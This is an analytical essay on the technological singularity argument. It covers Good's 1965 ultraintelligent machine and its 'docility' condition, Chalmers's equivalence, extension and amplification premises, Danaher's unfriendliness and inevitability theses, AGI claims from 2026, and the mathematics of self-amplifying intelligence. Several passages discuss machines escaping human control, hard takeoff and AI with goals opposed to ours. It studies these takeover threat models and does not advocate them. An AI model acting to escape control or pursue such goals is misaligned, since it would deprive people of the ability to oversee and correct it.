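# The technological singularity argument and whether it shows that machines will escape human control

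## What the singularity argument says and where it came from

The technological singularity is a hypothetical event in which machines become more intelligent than people and go on to design machines more intelligent than themselves, until machine intelligence far exceeds human intelligence. The argument for expecting it is that building a machine takes intelligence, so a machine more intelligent than its builders should be able to build a better one than they could, and its successor should be able to do the same. The process would continue unless something interrupted it.

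Mathematicians and science-fiction writers worked on the idea for decades before philosophers took much notice. The philosopher David Chalmers analyzed it in detail in *The Singularity* (2010). He thought the stakes justified the effort even if the chance of a singularity was small, because it could cure every known disease and end poverty, or it could end the human race. Other writers have drawn a firmer conclusion from the same few steps, that people would lose control of the machines or that the human era would be over. Even if the steps are sound, they may not support so strong a conclusion.

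### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Accounts of the singularity argument usually start with a paper by the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked on German codes with Alan Turing in the Second World War. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good then proposed a theory of the brain, because he expected the first such machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". The argument that made the paper famous takes up one paragraph.

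Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good argued that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from his book on the subject, the film-maker James Barrat complains that other writers almost always leave out both this condition and Good's sentence about survival.

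By Good's definition, the machine beats everyone at every intellectual activity, including designing machines, so the first round of improvement seems easy to accept. But the definition does not imply that later rounds will bring gains as large, and in that paragraph Good offers no argument that they will, only the word "unquestionably".

A definition also doesn't show that anyone will build such a machine, but Good had a rough argument about cost, which Barrat quotes. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had remarked that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since the usual method of making human brains is easier. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. The factor of two is a guess. Good's underlying idea, that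 the human level is not a natural stopping point, has held up better.

Chalmers ends his quotation of Good's paragraph just before the condition about docility, and so does Uziel Awret's *Introduction* (2012), which opens a journal issue of replies to Chalmers. The condition makes the paragraph less cheerful and much stranger. In Good's account, people must control the machine if the last invention is to turn out well, but he leaves it to the machine to explain how they can keep control, which it will do only if it is already docile. Chalmers does discuss how people might constrain such machines, but he does so later in his paper and treats it as a separate question from whether the machines will exist.

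Well before 1965, Good (1959) had described a machine designing a better machine, followed by an "explosion", in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*. He left open whether the result would be a Utopia or the extermination of the human race, and wrote that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". Others had already come close to the same idea. In a timeline of early writing on the danger, Luke Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes a 1949 lecture in which the mathematician John von Neumann said that automata above a certain critical size could produce others more complex than themselves, and that the process could become "explosive". Two years later, Turing expected thinking machines to "outstrip our feeble powers" before long and to take control at some stage.

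Late in life Good seems to have given up the hopeful half of his view. Barrat reports a biographical note that Good wrote in the third person in 1998, when the IEEE Computer Society gave him an award. Nobody read it out at the ceremony, and Barrat got his copy from Good's longtime assistant. In the note Good suspects that "survival" in his famous opening should be "extinction". He thinks international competition makes it impossible for people to stop the machines from taking over, and he writes of himself that "he thinks we are lemmings". Barrat presents this as a complete turnabout, which slightly overstates the change, since Good had listed extermination among the possible outcomes nearly forty years earlier. Good's reason for pessimism is rivalry between countries, and the argument about machines designing machines has no premise about that.

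### The word and its three meanings

Good never used the term "singularity". An early use in this connection is in *John von Neumann* (1958), an obituary by von Neumann's friend Stanislaw Ulam. Ulam recalled a conversation about how the ever faster progress of technology and the changes it brings to human life seemed to point towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form. He did not mention machines that design machines, and the preceding sentence is about von Neumann's worry that people may one day lose interest in science. It is unclear which of the two men chose the word. Both the mechanism and the name are therefore linked to von Neumann, but nothing in Ulam's recollection connects them to each other.

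The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge did connect them in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. In a passage quoted in SF Dictionary's *Singularity*, he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition as impenetrable as "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He was complaining partly as a novelist, since a writer who believes this can no longer extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future.

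Ten years later Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quoted both Ulam's sentence and Good's paragraph, including the condition about docility. He thought von Neumann had meant only ordinary progress, whereas for Vinge "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". He thought it could come about in several ways. Computers or large networks might wake up, people might become so closely joined to their computers that the pair counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the brain. He argued that Good had not followed the idea through, because such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

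Vinge later explained his choice of word in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*. In mathematics, he said, a singularity is a place where some regularity breaks down, and nothing there has to become infinite. In physics, it is a place where the rules change profoundly and what lies beyond is harder to know than what came before. The same year, the inventor Ray Kurzweil published *The Singularity Is Near*, a popular book that spread the term much further.

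By then the word had at least three meanings. Chalmers cites a classification by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, who linked each meaning to its best-known advocate. The school associated with Kurzweil uses the word for accelerating change, in which technology in general advances faster and faster. Vinge's school uses it for an event horizon, a point past which people cannot predict what happens. Good's school uses it for an intelligence explosion.

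A person can believe any one of these claims without the others. Technology might speed up for another century without any machine ever designing its successor. A single machine far above human ability might make everyone's forecasts useless, even if people built it and it never designed another. An intelligence explosion might be fairly predictable in the ways that matter most if the machines kept the aims their builders gave them. The claims also need different evidence. A chart of falling computing prices illustrates accelerating change well, but on its own it is a weak reason to expect machines to take over the design of machines.

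Chalmers treats Good's meaning of "singularity" as the core one, and he analyses the argument for a singularity in that sense. The argument does not require anything to become infinite, which physics would presumably forbid. It also does not require a "speed explosion", in which faster machines design still faster ones in ever less time. Chalmers considers a speed explosion logically independent of the singularity Good described, though the two would work well together.

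### Chalmers's premises

Good's paragraph runs several steps together. To pull them apart, Chalmers first distinguishes three grades of machine:

- *AI*, or human-level AI, matches or exceeds the average human in intelligence.
- *AI+* exceeds even the most intelligent human.
- *AI++*, or superintelligence, exceeds the most intelligent human by at least the margin that separates that person from a mouse.

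Awret's summary of the paper replaces Chalmers's mouse with ants. The argument still works, which suggests that the top grade can only be defined roughly.

These definitions assume that intelligence is one thing and that people and machines can be ranked on a single scale. Chalmers knows that many researchers dispute this, and he later offers a version of the argument that doesn't need this assumption. He also stipulates that intelligence is a matter of behaviour, so a machine that produces superintelligent results counts as superintelligent whether or not it is conscious or really understands anything. A machine that merely thinks the same thoughts twice as fast does not count as more intelligent. The human baseline is fixed at its present level, so a person with good enough electronic implants could qualify as AI+.

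With the grades in place, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI will exist (before long, absent defeaters).
2. If AI exists, AI+ will exist (soon after, absent defeaters).
3. If AI+ exists, AI++ will exist (soon after, absent defeaters).
4. So AI++ will exist (before too long, absent defeaters).

Chalmers calls the premises, in order, the equivalence, extension and amplification premises. The conclusion follows from them, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of the three. Writing them out lets critics see what rejecting each one would commit them to. Good's idea of machines designing better machines supports the amplification premise. This support depends on a proportionality thesis, which holds that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems.

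The argument allows much more time than the word "explosion" suggests. "Before long" means within centuries, "soon after" means within decades, and "before too long" means one "before long" plus two "soon afters". Chalmers chose these spans to be conservative, and they are conservative compared with the forecasts he lists. Good predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, Yudkowsky in 1996 expected a singularity by 2021 (an estimate he later dropped), and Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2030. Good's and Yudkowsky's dates have passed without the predicted events. Writing in 2010, Chalmers said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades but thought it somewhat more likely than not before 2100.

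Because Chalmers's argument allows centuries, a missed near-term date would not refute it, but its conclusion could also come true undramatically. If human-level AI arrived in 2090, AI+ forty years later, and superintelligence forty years after that, every step of the argument would hold, yet people alive at the time might not notice anything like an explosion. Chalmers thinks "within years" would be a reasonable reading of "soon after", but the argument as he states it does not require that reading.

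The other qualification, "absent defeaters", is important even though it appears in brackets. A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create further intelligent systems. Chalmers divides defeaters into unfavourable circumstances, such as a nuclear war that sets technology back, and lack of motivation, as when people or their successors decide that a singularity would be bad and prevent the research. He does not define a defeater as whatever would stop a singularity, since the conclusion would then amount to saying that superintelligence will come unless something prevents it. Even so, the argument is about what people and machines will be able to do, so a world in which everyone could build superintelligence but nobody ever chose to would not refute it. A shortage of resources is harder to classify because, as Chalmers concedes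 in a footnote, it might keep a system from using its capacity, or it might mean that the system never had that capacity.

### Four claims that travel together

People who argue about the singularity are often arguing about four claims at once: that superintelligence will come, that it will come fast, that people will lose control of it, and that the human era will end. Vinge goes from the means of creating superhuman intelligence to the end of the human era within two sentences of his abstract, and he describes the change as "beyond any hope of control".

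Chalmers's conclusion is only the first of the four, with a loose date. He uses the explosion to support his third premise, but the conclusion does not strictly include it, since "AI++ will exist" would be just as true if human engineers had built every generation themselves.

The claim that a takeoff would be fast needs its own argument, and the speed affects what happens afterward. In his 2005 talk, Vinge distinguished a soft takeoff, which takes years and may have no clear beginning or end, from a hard takeoff, which might be over in less than 100 hours with no obvious warning. He saw many reasons to be hopeful about a soft takeoff but found it "very difficult to muster optimism" about a hard one, since it would resemble a natural disaster more than a social change and might well be beyond any rational planning.

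Loss of control also depends on what the machines could do in the world and what they would be trying to do, and neither follows from their being very intelligent. The end of the human era is a separate outcome. People might lose control of the machines and go on living under them, as animals live under us, or they might end the human era deliberately by altering themselves until the word "human" no longer fitted.

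John Danaher divided the subject differently, partly because he thought Chalmers's analysis did not make clear enough why anyone should worry. In *The Singularity* (2012), on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions, he set out three theses. The explosion thesis is that each machine will create a more intelligent one, up to some limit of intelligence or resources. The unfriendliness thesis is that any AI+ or AI++ is highly likely to have goals opposed to ours, or to act against our goals. The inevitability thesis is that people cannot avoid creating an unfriendly AI+. Each thesis is one point on a scale, and Danaher takes the intermediate positions seriously. For instance, one can hold that an unfriendly AI+ is unavoidable but that people could confine it to keep it from achieving its aims.

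For Danaher, catastrophe follows only if machines exceed human intelligence, their goals are hostile to ours, and people cannot avoid creating machines that are both hostile and able to get their way. He does not require a full intelligence explosion, because AI+ that never went on to AI++ could do many of the same things. He was also not sure it mattered whether AI+ is a decade or a thousand years away. He devotes a separate thesis to whether people could decide against building such machines and stick to that decision. Chalmers covers this question in two words, as a matter of defeaters, which his conclusion sets aside, but Danaher has to answer it before he can conclude that catastrophe will follow.

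He also said how strongly he believed each thesis, but warned that he was unsure he could estimate some of them at all. He put the chance of AI+ at about 0.75 and thought it more likely than not that a highly competent AI+ would have goals opposed to ours. He was most pessimistic about inevitability, because he thought people tend to build whatever is feasible and brings a strategic advantage. He found the explosion itself plausible but could not put a number on it.

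## Whether AI will reach human level and then pass it

Danaher's estimate of 0.75 for AI+ covers two of Chalmers's premises, that machines will match an average person and that they will soon afterwards surpass the cleverest one. Chalmers defends these separately, with different arguments. He argues that machines can match people because brains exist and evolution produced them, and that machines will then surpass people because technologies usually improve once somebody has got them to work. When he wrote in 2010, he thought nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, so he had to argue from what was possible. By late 2026, people could also assess the premises by looking at what existing machines could do.

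### Emulating the brain

To emulate a brain, in Chalmers's usage, is to simulate its internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. His main argument for the equivalence premise has three steps:

1. The brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will be able to emulate it.
3. An emulated brain would be a human-level AI.

Chalmers defines a machine as a complex system whose parts obey laws and interact according to laws. He sees no reason to make an exception for the brain, since every other organ in the body seems to be a machine in this sense. He thinks people will be able to emulate the brain because a simulation can in principle follow physical processes as closely as anyone likes, and because biologists keep getting better at modelling living systems. The last step is nearly true by definition, because if we measure intelligence by behaviour, a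 system that behaves roughly as people do is roughly as intelligent as they are.

All three steps have well-known opponents. In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas used Gödel's theorem to argue that people are more sophisticated than any machine. Under the theorem, any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. Lucas thought a person could always see that the statement a given machine cannot prove is true. Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose argued that no computer could emulate human thought. Dreyfus held that the brain does not work by following symbolic rules, and Penrose held that it relies on quantum processes no algorithm can capture.

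Chalmers thinks all these arguments fail, but here he replies that they are irrelevant, because the singularity argument does not require an AI to be a conventional computer program. Penrose still regards the brain as a mechanical system, and Dreyfus allows that it may be one that works more like a network of neurons than a rule book. If they are right, engineers could build devices that exploit the same processes. This reply works better against Penrose and Dreyfus than against Lucas, who held that people surpass machines of every kind. But if Penrose is right that thinking depends on physics that computers cannot reproduce, faster computers will not help, and it becomes hard to say whether "within centuries" allows enough time.

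John Searle and Ned Block made a different objection, that an emulation might behave exactly like a person yet lack consciousness or understanding. Chalmers defines intelligence by behaviour to deal with this. He disagrees with Searle and Block, but he doesn't need to prove them wrong, because a machine whose work appears superintelligent will transform the world whether or not it has a mind. That seems fair in an argument about what will happen, but their objection applies fully to the question of whether an uploaded human would still be a conscious person.

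The definition does not help against someone who thinks that a nonphysical mind acts on the brain, because such a mind would affect behaviour. If engineers could neither build nor imitate its influence, human-level AI might be impossible. Chalmers has some sympathy for dualism about consciousness, but he sees little evidence for this stronger kind, though he accepts that nobody has ruled it out.

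In 2012, Chalmers answered the 26 replies to his paper. He counted seven commentators as wholehearted sceptics and complained that only three of those had engaged with his arguments in detail. One was the cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky. According to Awret's summary, Plotnitsky denied that a simulation can follow microphysical processes arbitrarily closely. Plotnitsky also suggested that the brain may be too complex to emulate in the time allowed.

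Chalmers replied with a timetable based on what he called "seat-of-the-pants estimates". He thought it more than likely that by 2100 people would be able to simulate individual neurons very well, along with their connections and the way those connections change. He allowed another century for whatever else matters inside neurons and in the brain's overall layout, and a third for the body and its surroundings. This does answer Plotnitsky, since an emulation that only has to reproduce approximate behaviour can leave out a great deal of physics. But the timetable runs to about 2300, and although Chalmers meant it to be conservative, it is hard to reconcile with his view that human-level AI is more likely than not before 2100. Either emulation would have to arrive much sooner, or most of his confidence about this century must come from other ways of building AI.

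Other commentators thought that a machine built to process information would lack something essential. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield thought it would lack understanding, and Francis Heylighen, who works in cybernetics, thought it would lack a body in an environment. Chalmers answered that the same argument can be made with intelligence defined as understanding, and that engineers can give an AI a robot body or simulate its surroundings. The AI researcher Igor Aleksander objected that nobody can design a mind better than ours without a complete psychology of the human mind. But brute-force emulation would need little theory, and a machine that learns or evolves might become intelligent in a very different way from humans.

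### Repeating what evolution did

Chalmers's second argument for human-level AI is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. He adds that evolution must have done this mechanically and without a miracle, to exclude divine help or absurd luck. The roboticist Hans Moravec made a similar argument in the 1970s. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavy things could fly long before people built aeroplanes, and in his view brains likewise show that physical things can think.

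Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, found a gap in this reasoning. They compared two possible worlds. In one, a smooth path of small improvements leads from simple nervous systems to human intelligence, and most planets with life develop it. In the other, workable designs are so rare that only one living planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ does. In both worlds, all observers will find that evolution produced intelligence on their own planet. We therefore cannot tell from the bare fact that we evolved whether intelligence evolves easily.

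How much this objection weakens the evolutionary argument depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from the fact that one exists. On one view, the Self-Indication Assumption, a hypothesis becomes more probable if it implies more observers. That favours easy evolution, since a universe where intelligence evolves easily has far more minds in it. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people will find it objectionable to reach this conclusion almost before examining any evidence. Those who reject the assumption have to search the evolutionary record for clues that our own existence does not guarantee. The intelligence of octopuses is one such clue, because they belong to a lineage distant from our own ancestors, who had to become intelligent for us to be here.

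Under these rival views, Shulman and Bostrom concluded that the record is still consistent with intelligence being exceedingly hard to evolve. But the record rules out many particular ways it could be hard, so the argument should still raise our confidence in human-level AI somewhat. Awret's introduction to their paper attributes a firmer conclusion to them than the one they wrote, namely that human-level intelligence is not exceedingly improbable on an Earth-like planet.

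Even if human-level intelligence evolved easily, engineers might find it hard to build. One approach would be to rerun evolution on computers, and Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computing power this would take. They put the number of insects alive at about 10¹⁹, assumed each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, and multiplied by ten to cover other animals, which makes about 10²⁵ neurons. Simulating that many neurons over a billion years of evolution, with one year to run the simulation, would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, depending mostly on how much detail each neuron needs. The fastest supercomputer of the time could perform 10¹⁶. Computing power was then growing tenfold roughly every 6.7 years, so a century of growth at that rate would barely reach the bottom of the range.

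Engineers could certainly avoid much of this effort. They would not have to evolve immune systems or cell chemistry, and they could select for intelligence directly, which nature mostly did not do. Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether these shortcuts would reduce the effort by five orders of magnitude or twenty-five, and the project's feasibility depends on which it is.

The alternative is to claim that human engineers are clever enough to find their own way to something evolution found easily. But as Shulman and Bostrom point out, evidence for that has to come from outside the evolutionary argument, and if we had enough of it, we would hardly need that argument. I think this is the more serious problem, because it remains even if intelligence did not need rare luck to evolve on Earth.

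Chalmers was fairly sympathetic to the Self-Indication Assumption and gave some weight to the evidence from octopuses. In reply to Plotnitsky, who had raised complexity as an objection here too, he said that artificial evolution need not repeat natural history, only find some process similar enough to yield intelligence. Even so, he conceded that the evolutionary argument should have "a secondary role" and that emulation should be the main support for the premise. He added that one sound argument is enough. That is true, but it leaves the premise resting mainly on emulation, which has a three-century timetable.

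### Bringsjord's argument from computability

The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord thought that the theory of computation refutes Chalmers. An ordinary computer can solve only the problems that a Turing machine, an idealized computer, can solve, but mathematicians can describe hypothetical machines that would solve more. Bringsjord argued that a machine of the ordinary kind can never create one of the stronger kind, so a series of designs that starts with ordinary AI will never reach superintelligence. He also held that people already belong to the stronger kind, in which case ordinary AI could not even reach human level.

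Chalmers's best answer, of several, is that intelligence does not correspond to computational class. Mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein may all be equivalent to Turing machines in the relevant sense, yet they differ enormously in intelligence, and Bringsjord gives no reason to think that Einstein is near the top of the range. Chalmers also doubted the claim that an ordinary computer can never create a stronger machine. The theorem covers only a computer working with its own resources and digital inputs and outputs. A computer that could manipulate physical processes might use them to build the stronger machine, if nature allows such machines.

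Some people argue from Gödel's theorem that human minds can do things no computer can. Chalmers thinks these arguments fail. Even if they succeeded, some natural process in the brain would presumably explain our extra ability, and engineers could try to use it too.

Wiedermann (2012) similarly argued that human-level intelligence has an upper bound in a class of problems so hard that even exponential growth in computing power would not help solve them. Chalmers's point about Einstein seems to apply here too. A machine could be far better than any person at science, strategy and engineering without solving any problem that no computer can solve.

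### Methods that can go on improving

Chalmers argues that if somebody builds a human-level AI using an *extendible method*, AI+ will follow soon after. He defines an extendible method as one that people can easily improve to yield more intelligent systems, and most of the argument follows from this definition. The only real question is whether the method that first produces human-level AI will be extendible, or will at least lead quickly to one that is.

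Some methods of producing human-level intelligence cannot be improved to produce greater intelligence. Chalmers gives the example of biological reproduction, which creates human-level intelligence every day but offers no obvious way to make children more intelligent, though genetic engineering might change that. Brain emulation has a similar limit, because beyond a certain point, improving an emulation only makes it a more faithful copy of the same brain. Running the copy faster would not make it AI+, Chalmers's term for AI above human level, because he does not count speed as intelligence.

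Brain emulation does not by itself lead beyond human-level AI. This limitation became more important in 2012, when Chalmers gave less weight to the evolutionary argument and emulation became his main reason for expecting human-level AI. He had already offered an answer in his original paper. Emulated brains running on fast hardware or in large groups could do AI research, people could modify them, and studying them might reveal how thinking works. That is plausible, but it makes the step to AI+ a second research project, so whether AI+ arrives "soon after" human-level AI depends on how well that project goes.

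Machine learning looks much easier to extend. If engineers produce a human-level AI by training it, they can presumably improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Artificial evolution and hand-written programs could presumably be extended too, though Chalmers doubted that anyone would reach human level by writing a program by hand. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that no method is extendible without limit, but this premise requires only that the method can be extended far enough to surpass the cleverest human.

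People might also improve themselves with drugs, surgery, genetic changes or implants, without first building a human-level machine. Chalmers expects a biological core to limit how far this could go, so he treats it as at best the first stage of an intelligence explosion.

A critic could resist the extension premise by arguing that humans are already about as intelligent as anything can be, that we are on a local peak with no easy path to anything higher, or that our ability to create intelligence happens to run out at exactly our own level. Chalmers finds these ideas possible but not very plausible. In Edge's *Is Superintelligence Impossible?*, a conversation with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, he said that the hundred billion or so human minds so far are "just the tiniest corner" of the space of possible minds. This counts against the idea that we are at the top, but less strongly against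 the local peak, because a vast space can still be hard to cross from where we are.

### Whether it had happened by late 2026

Chalmers said that human-level AI before 2040 would surprise him. Sixteen years later, the best evidence for his first premise came from trained neural networks. He had listed machine learning among the possible routes, but based neither of his two arguments on it.

One of the most discussed results came from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments in which a system must work out the goal and the rules without instructions. In the spring of 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% by September. It also used fewer actions than the median human tester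 on 96% of the levels. On OpenAI's launch page, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation called the model "a meaningful step change".

Many people saw a higher score for Astra, 99.9%, which came from a different harness, the software that connects a model to the test. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. The technology site TNW explained in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to none, well above its best result in the standard harness. Widely repeated comparisons set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol had used the standard harness. The fair comparison is between Sol's 7.8% and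 Astra's 62.7% in that same harness, which is still a large jump.

The higher figure is legitimate under Chalmers's behavioural definition, because a model together with its harness is also a system. But both figures measure only one kind of task, and ARC Prize did not claim that Astra was artificial general intelligence (AGI), the industry's usual name for human-level AI.

Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, announced that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI that he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold. That September, Musser observed in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that people in general had come to use the term loosely.

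Chalmers's definition of human-level AI does not settle whether AI has reached that level, because he never says how to weigh one ability against another. If strength in mathematics and programming can make up for weakness elsewhere, there is a respectable case that the best systems of late 2026 qualify. The case is much weaker under Shulman and Bostrom's stricter standard, which requires a machine to match or exceed people in virtually every domain of interest. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that in April 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thought AI models still fell short because they did not go on learning from new experience as people do, lost track of information over long tasks, and made elementary errors of reasoning. Astra came out five months later and may have narrowed some of these gaps, but a high score in a set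 of game-like environments cannot show that it closed them. These are all failures of behaviour, so, unlike Searle's objection, they count against human-level AI even on Chalmers's definition.

Hassabis expects the gaps to close soon. Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026) reports that in January 2026 he gave a 50% chance of AI reaching human-level cognitive capabilities by the end of the decade. Tom's Guide reported that by October his date was 2028 or 2029, whereas the previous December he had spoken of five to ten years. His forecast deserves somewhat less weight because he runs one of the companies trying to build AGI and has acknowledged that he used some of his urgent language to get the attention of governments and the public. Toby Ord of Oxford University told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in July 2026 that AGI could easily be more than a decade away.

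If Hassabis is right, human-level AI will arrive more than ten years earlier than Chalmers thought likely. If Ord's slower possibility comes true, Chalmers's 2010 forecast could still be about right. Either date would satisfy the argument's premise, which allows centuries for human-level AI to arrive.

Forecasters also differ in the level of ability they are predicting. At the same session in January, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, stood by his prediction that AI systems would match Nobel laureates across several fields by 2026 or 2027. On Chalmers's scale, that is much closer to AI+ than to an average human.

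The stricter the definition of human-level AI, the less the argument depends on the extension premise. Shulman and Bostrom noted in 2012 that software was already superhuman in many fields, so they thought a uniformly human-level machine unlikely unless it was a close copy of a brain. A machine that matches people at every task will already be far ahead of them at the ones it does best. By the time everyone agrees that human-level AI exists, it may be hard to identify a period when it was not also AI+ in most respects that matter.

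## Whether smarter machines would build still smarter ones

Chalmers's last premise, the amplification premise, is that once AI+ exists, superintelligence will follow soon after, absent defeaters. The premise does not need an exact boundary between human-level AI and AI+, on which people may never agree. Chalmers argues for it by induction. Mathematicians use this method to prove that something is true of every whole number, by showing that it is true of the first number and that whenever it is true of one number, it is also true of the next. In Chalmers's argument, each number stands for a generation of machines.

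### The induction

Call the first AI+ AI₁, and call its maker AI₀, whether the maker is human or artificial. If no sharp line separates AI+ from lesser systems, AI₁ can be any AI+ that is more intelligent than its maker. The difference in intelligence between the two is δ (delta), and it sets the minimum size of every later step. AI₂ is a machine that AI₁ creates and that surpasses AI₁ by at least δ, AI₃ does the same to AI₂, and so on. Chalmers then reasons as follows:

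1. If AI+ exists, AI₁ exists.
2. If any generation AIₙ exists, the next generation AIₙ₊₁ will exist, absent defeaters.
3. If every generation exists, superintelligence will exist.
4. So if AI+ exists, superintelligence will exist, absent defeaters.

The second line is the one a critic can dispute. The first is true by definition, and the third is close to simple addition, because enough equal steps will cross any finite gap.

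Part of the second line is also a matter of definition, since without defeaters a system that can build a successor will build one. The rest is the claim that if one system surpasses another by at least δ, the best machine it can build surpasses the best machine the other can build by at least δ. AI₀ could build AI₁, and AI₁ surpasses AI₀ by δ, so AI₁ can build a machine at least δ better than itself, which is AI₂. The same reasoning applied to AI₁ and AI₂ gives AI₃.

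This claim about capacity is the proportionality thesis, which Chalmers calls the most crucial assumption in the argument. Good's paragraph is persuasive because most people readily believe that a cleverer designer builds better machines. The thesis is stronger, because it also requires each improvement to reach a minimum size, through generation after generation of machines that nobody has seen.

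The induction does not establish how long a generation takes. To justify "soon after", Chalmers also assumes that AI+ will run on hardware much faster than the brain, so that later steps take much less time than the first.

The chain could also start with a system well below the human level, if that system could design a better one or improve itself. Chalmers mentions the Gödel machine, AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber's proposal for a program that rewrites its own code when it can prove that the change will help. Schmidhuber thought this work was well on the way to an intelligence explosion, but in 2012 Chalmers was wary because working versions lagged so far behind the theory. Chalmers considered humans the clearest case of a system able to start the chain.

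### A capacity that amplifies itself

Many people doubt that intelligence is a single thing, so Chalmers restates the argument for any capacity that we can compare between systems. Let G(x) be how much of this capacity a system x has, and let G′(x) be the highest G of any system that x can create. If G measures programming ability, which is one of his examples, then G′(x) is the ability of the best programmer that x could build.

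G is self-amplifying, starting from us, if two conditions hold:

- G′(us) > G(us), so people can build something with more of the capacity than people have.
- Whenever a system *a* further down the line has more G than a system *b*, G′(a)/G′(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b).

The second condition is the exact form of the proportionality thesis. Rearranging it gives G′(a)/G(a) ≥ G′(b)/G(b), so the percentage by which a system can improve on itself never falls as systems get better.

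Suppose that people score 100 and can build a machine that scores 110. The machine has 1.1 times our ability, so under the second condition the best machine it can build must score at least 1.1 times 110, or 121. The next scores at least 133.1, and the nth scores at least 100 × 1.1ⁿ. Chalmers suggests a hundred times human intelligence as one possible threshold for superintelligence. Steady gains of 10% first cross that threshold in the 49th generation, which scores about 107 times the human level.

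In Chalmers's own example of how the thesis might fail, the first gain is again 10%, but the next gains are 5%, 2.5% and so on. The scores are then 110, 115.5, 118.4 and 119.9. Every machine is better than its maker and the improvement never stops, but the scores approach a limit of about 1.21 times the starting score. The second condition fails at the first step, because people built a machine 10% better than themselves and that machine can build one only 5% better than itself.

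It is therefore not enough for each machine to be able to build a better one, which is roughly all that Good's paragraph offers.

Some shrinking gains do add up without limit. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), from the research group Forethought, gives the example of gains inversely proportional to the number of generations so far. Gains of 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on follow this pattern and would eventually carry the machines past any score. But reaching a hundred times the starting score would take about 6 × 10¹⁹ generations, or some two trillion years at one generation per second. The first two gains are the same as in the series that stalls at 1.21, so nobody could tell the two series apart after only two generations.

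The thesis only has to hold for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence, and that number depends heavily on how much each generation improves on the last. A hundredfold rise takes 12 generations if each improves by 50%, but 463 if each improves by 1%. Chalmers also allows the thesis to cover only one class of systems, provided that people can build the first member and each member can build a better one of the same class.

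With these restrictions, a critic can't refute the argument by pointing to one type of machine that stops improving, or to a physical limit far above the superintelligent level. But the restrictions provide no evidence that a suitable class exists. Chalmers's formal version specifies exactly what such a class would have to be like, but does not identify one.

### The choice of scale

The size of a gain in intelligence depends on the scale used to measure it, so machines that satisfy the thesis on one scale may not satisfy it on another. Chalmers concedes that if the argument succeeds on one measure, there is almost certainly another, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails. Suppose that successive machines score 100, 200, 400 and 800. Their growth is proportional, because each gain is 100%. The ordinary logarithms of these scores are 2, 2.30, 2.60 and 2.90. On this scale the same machines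 show diminishing returns, with gains of 15%, 13% and 12%.

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, a reply to Chalmers, rescaled intelligence in the opposite direction. If perfect chess play scores 1 and successive programs score 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, the gains are 10% and then 0.9%, and no program can pass 1. Replacing each score I with 1/(1−I) turns the same scores into 10, 100 and 1,000, and growth has no ceiling. Hutter thought this would be a singularity in the mathematical sense but probably not a real intelligence explosion. He found the original scale more plausible, because a program that gains a thousandth of a point on it is only a tiny bit more intelligent.

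Chalmers would make the same kind of judgment. He answers the rescaling problem by admitting only measures that agree well enough with our intuitions about intelligence, so that we would call a machine with a very high score superintelligent. He also suggests treating δ as a ratio, and superintelligence as a fixed multiple of human intelligence. This deals with the related objection that many increases of a fixed size might never add up to superintelligence.

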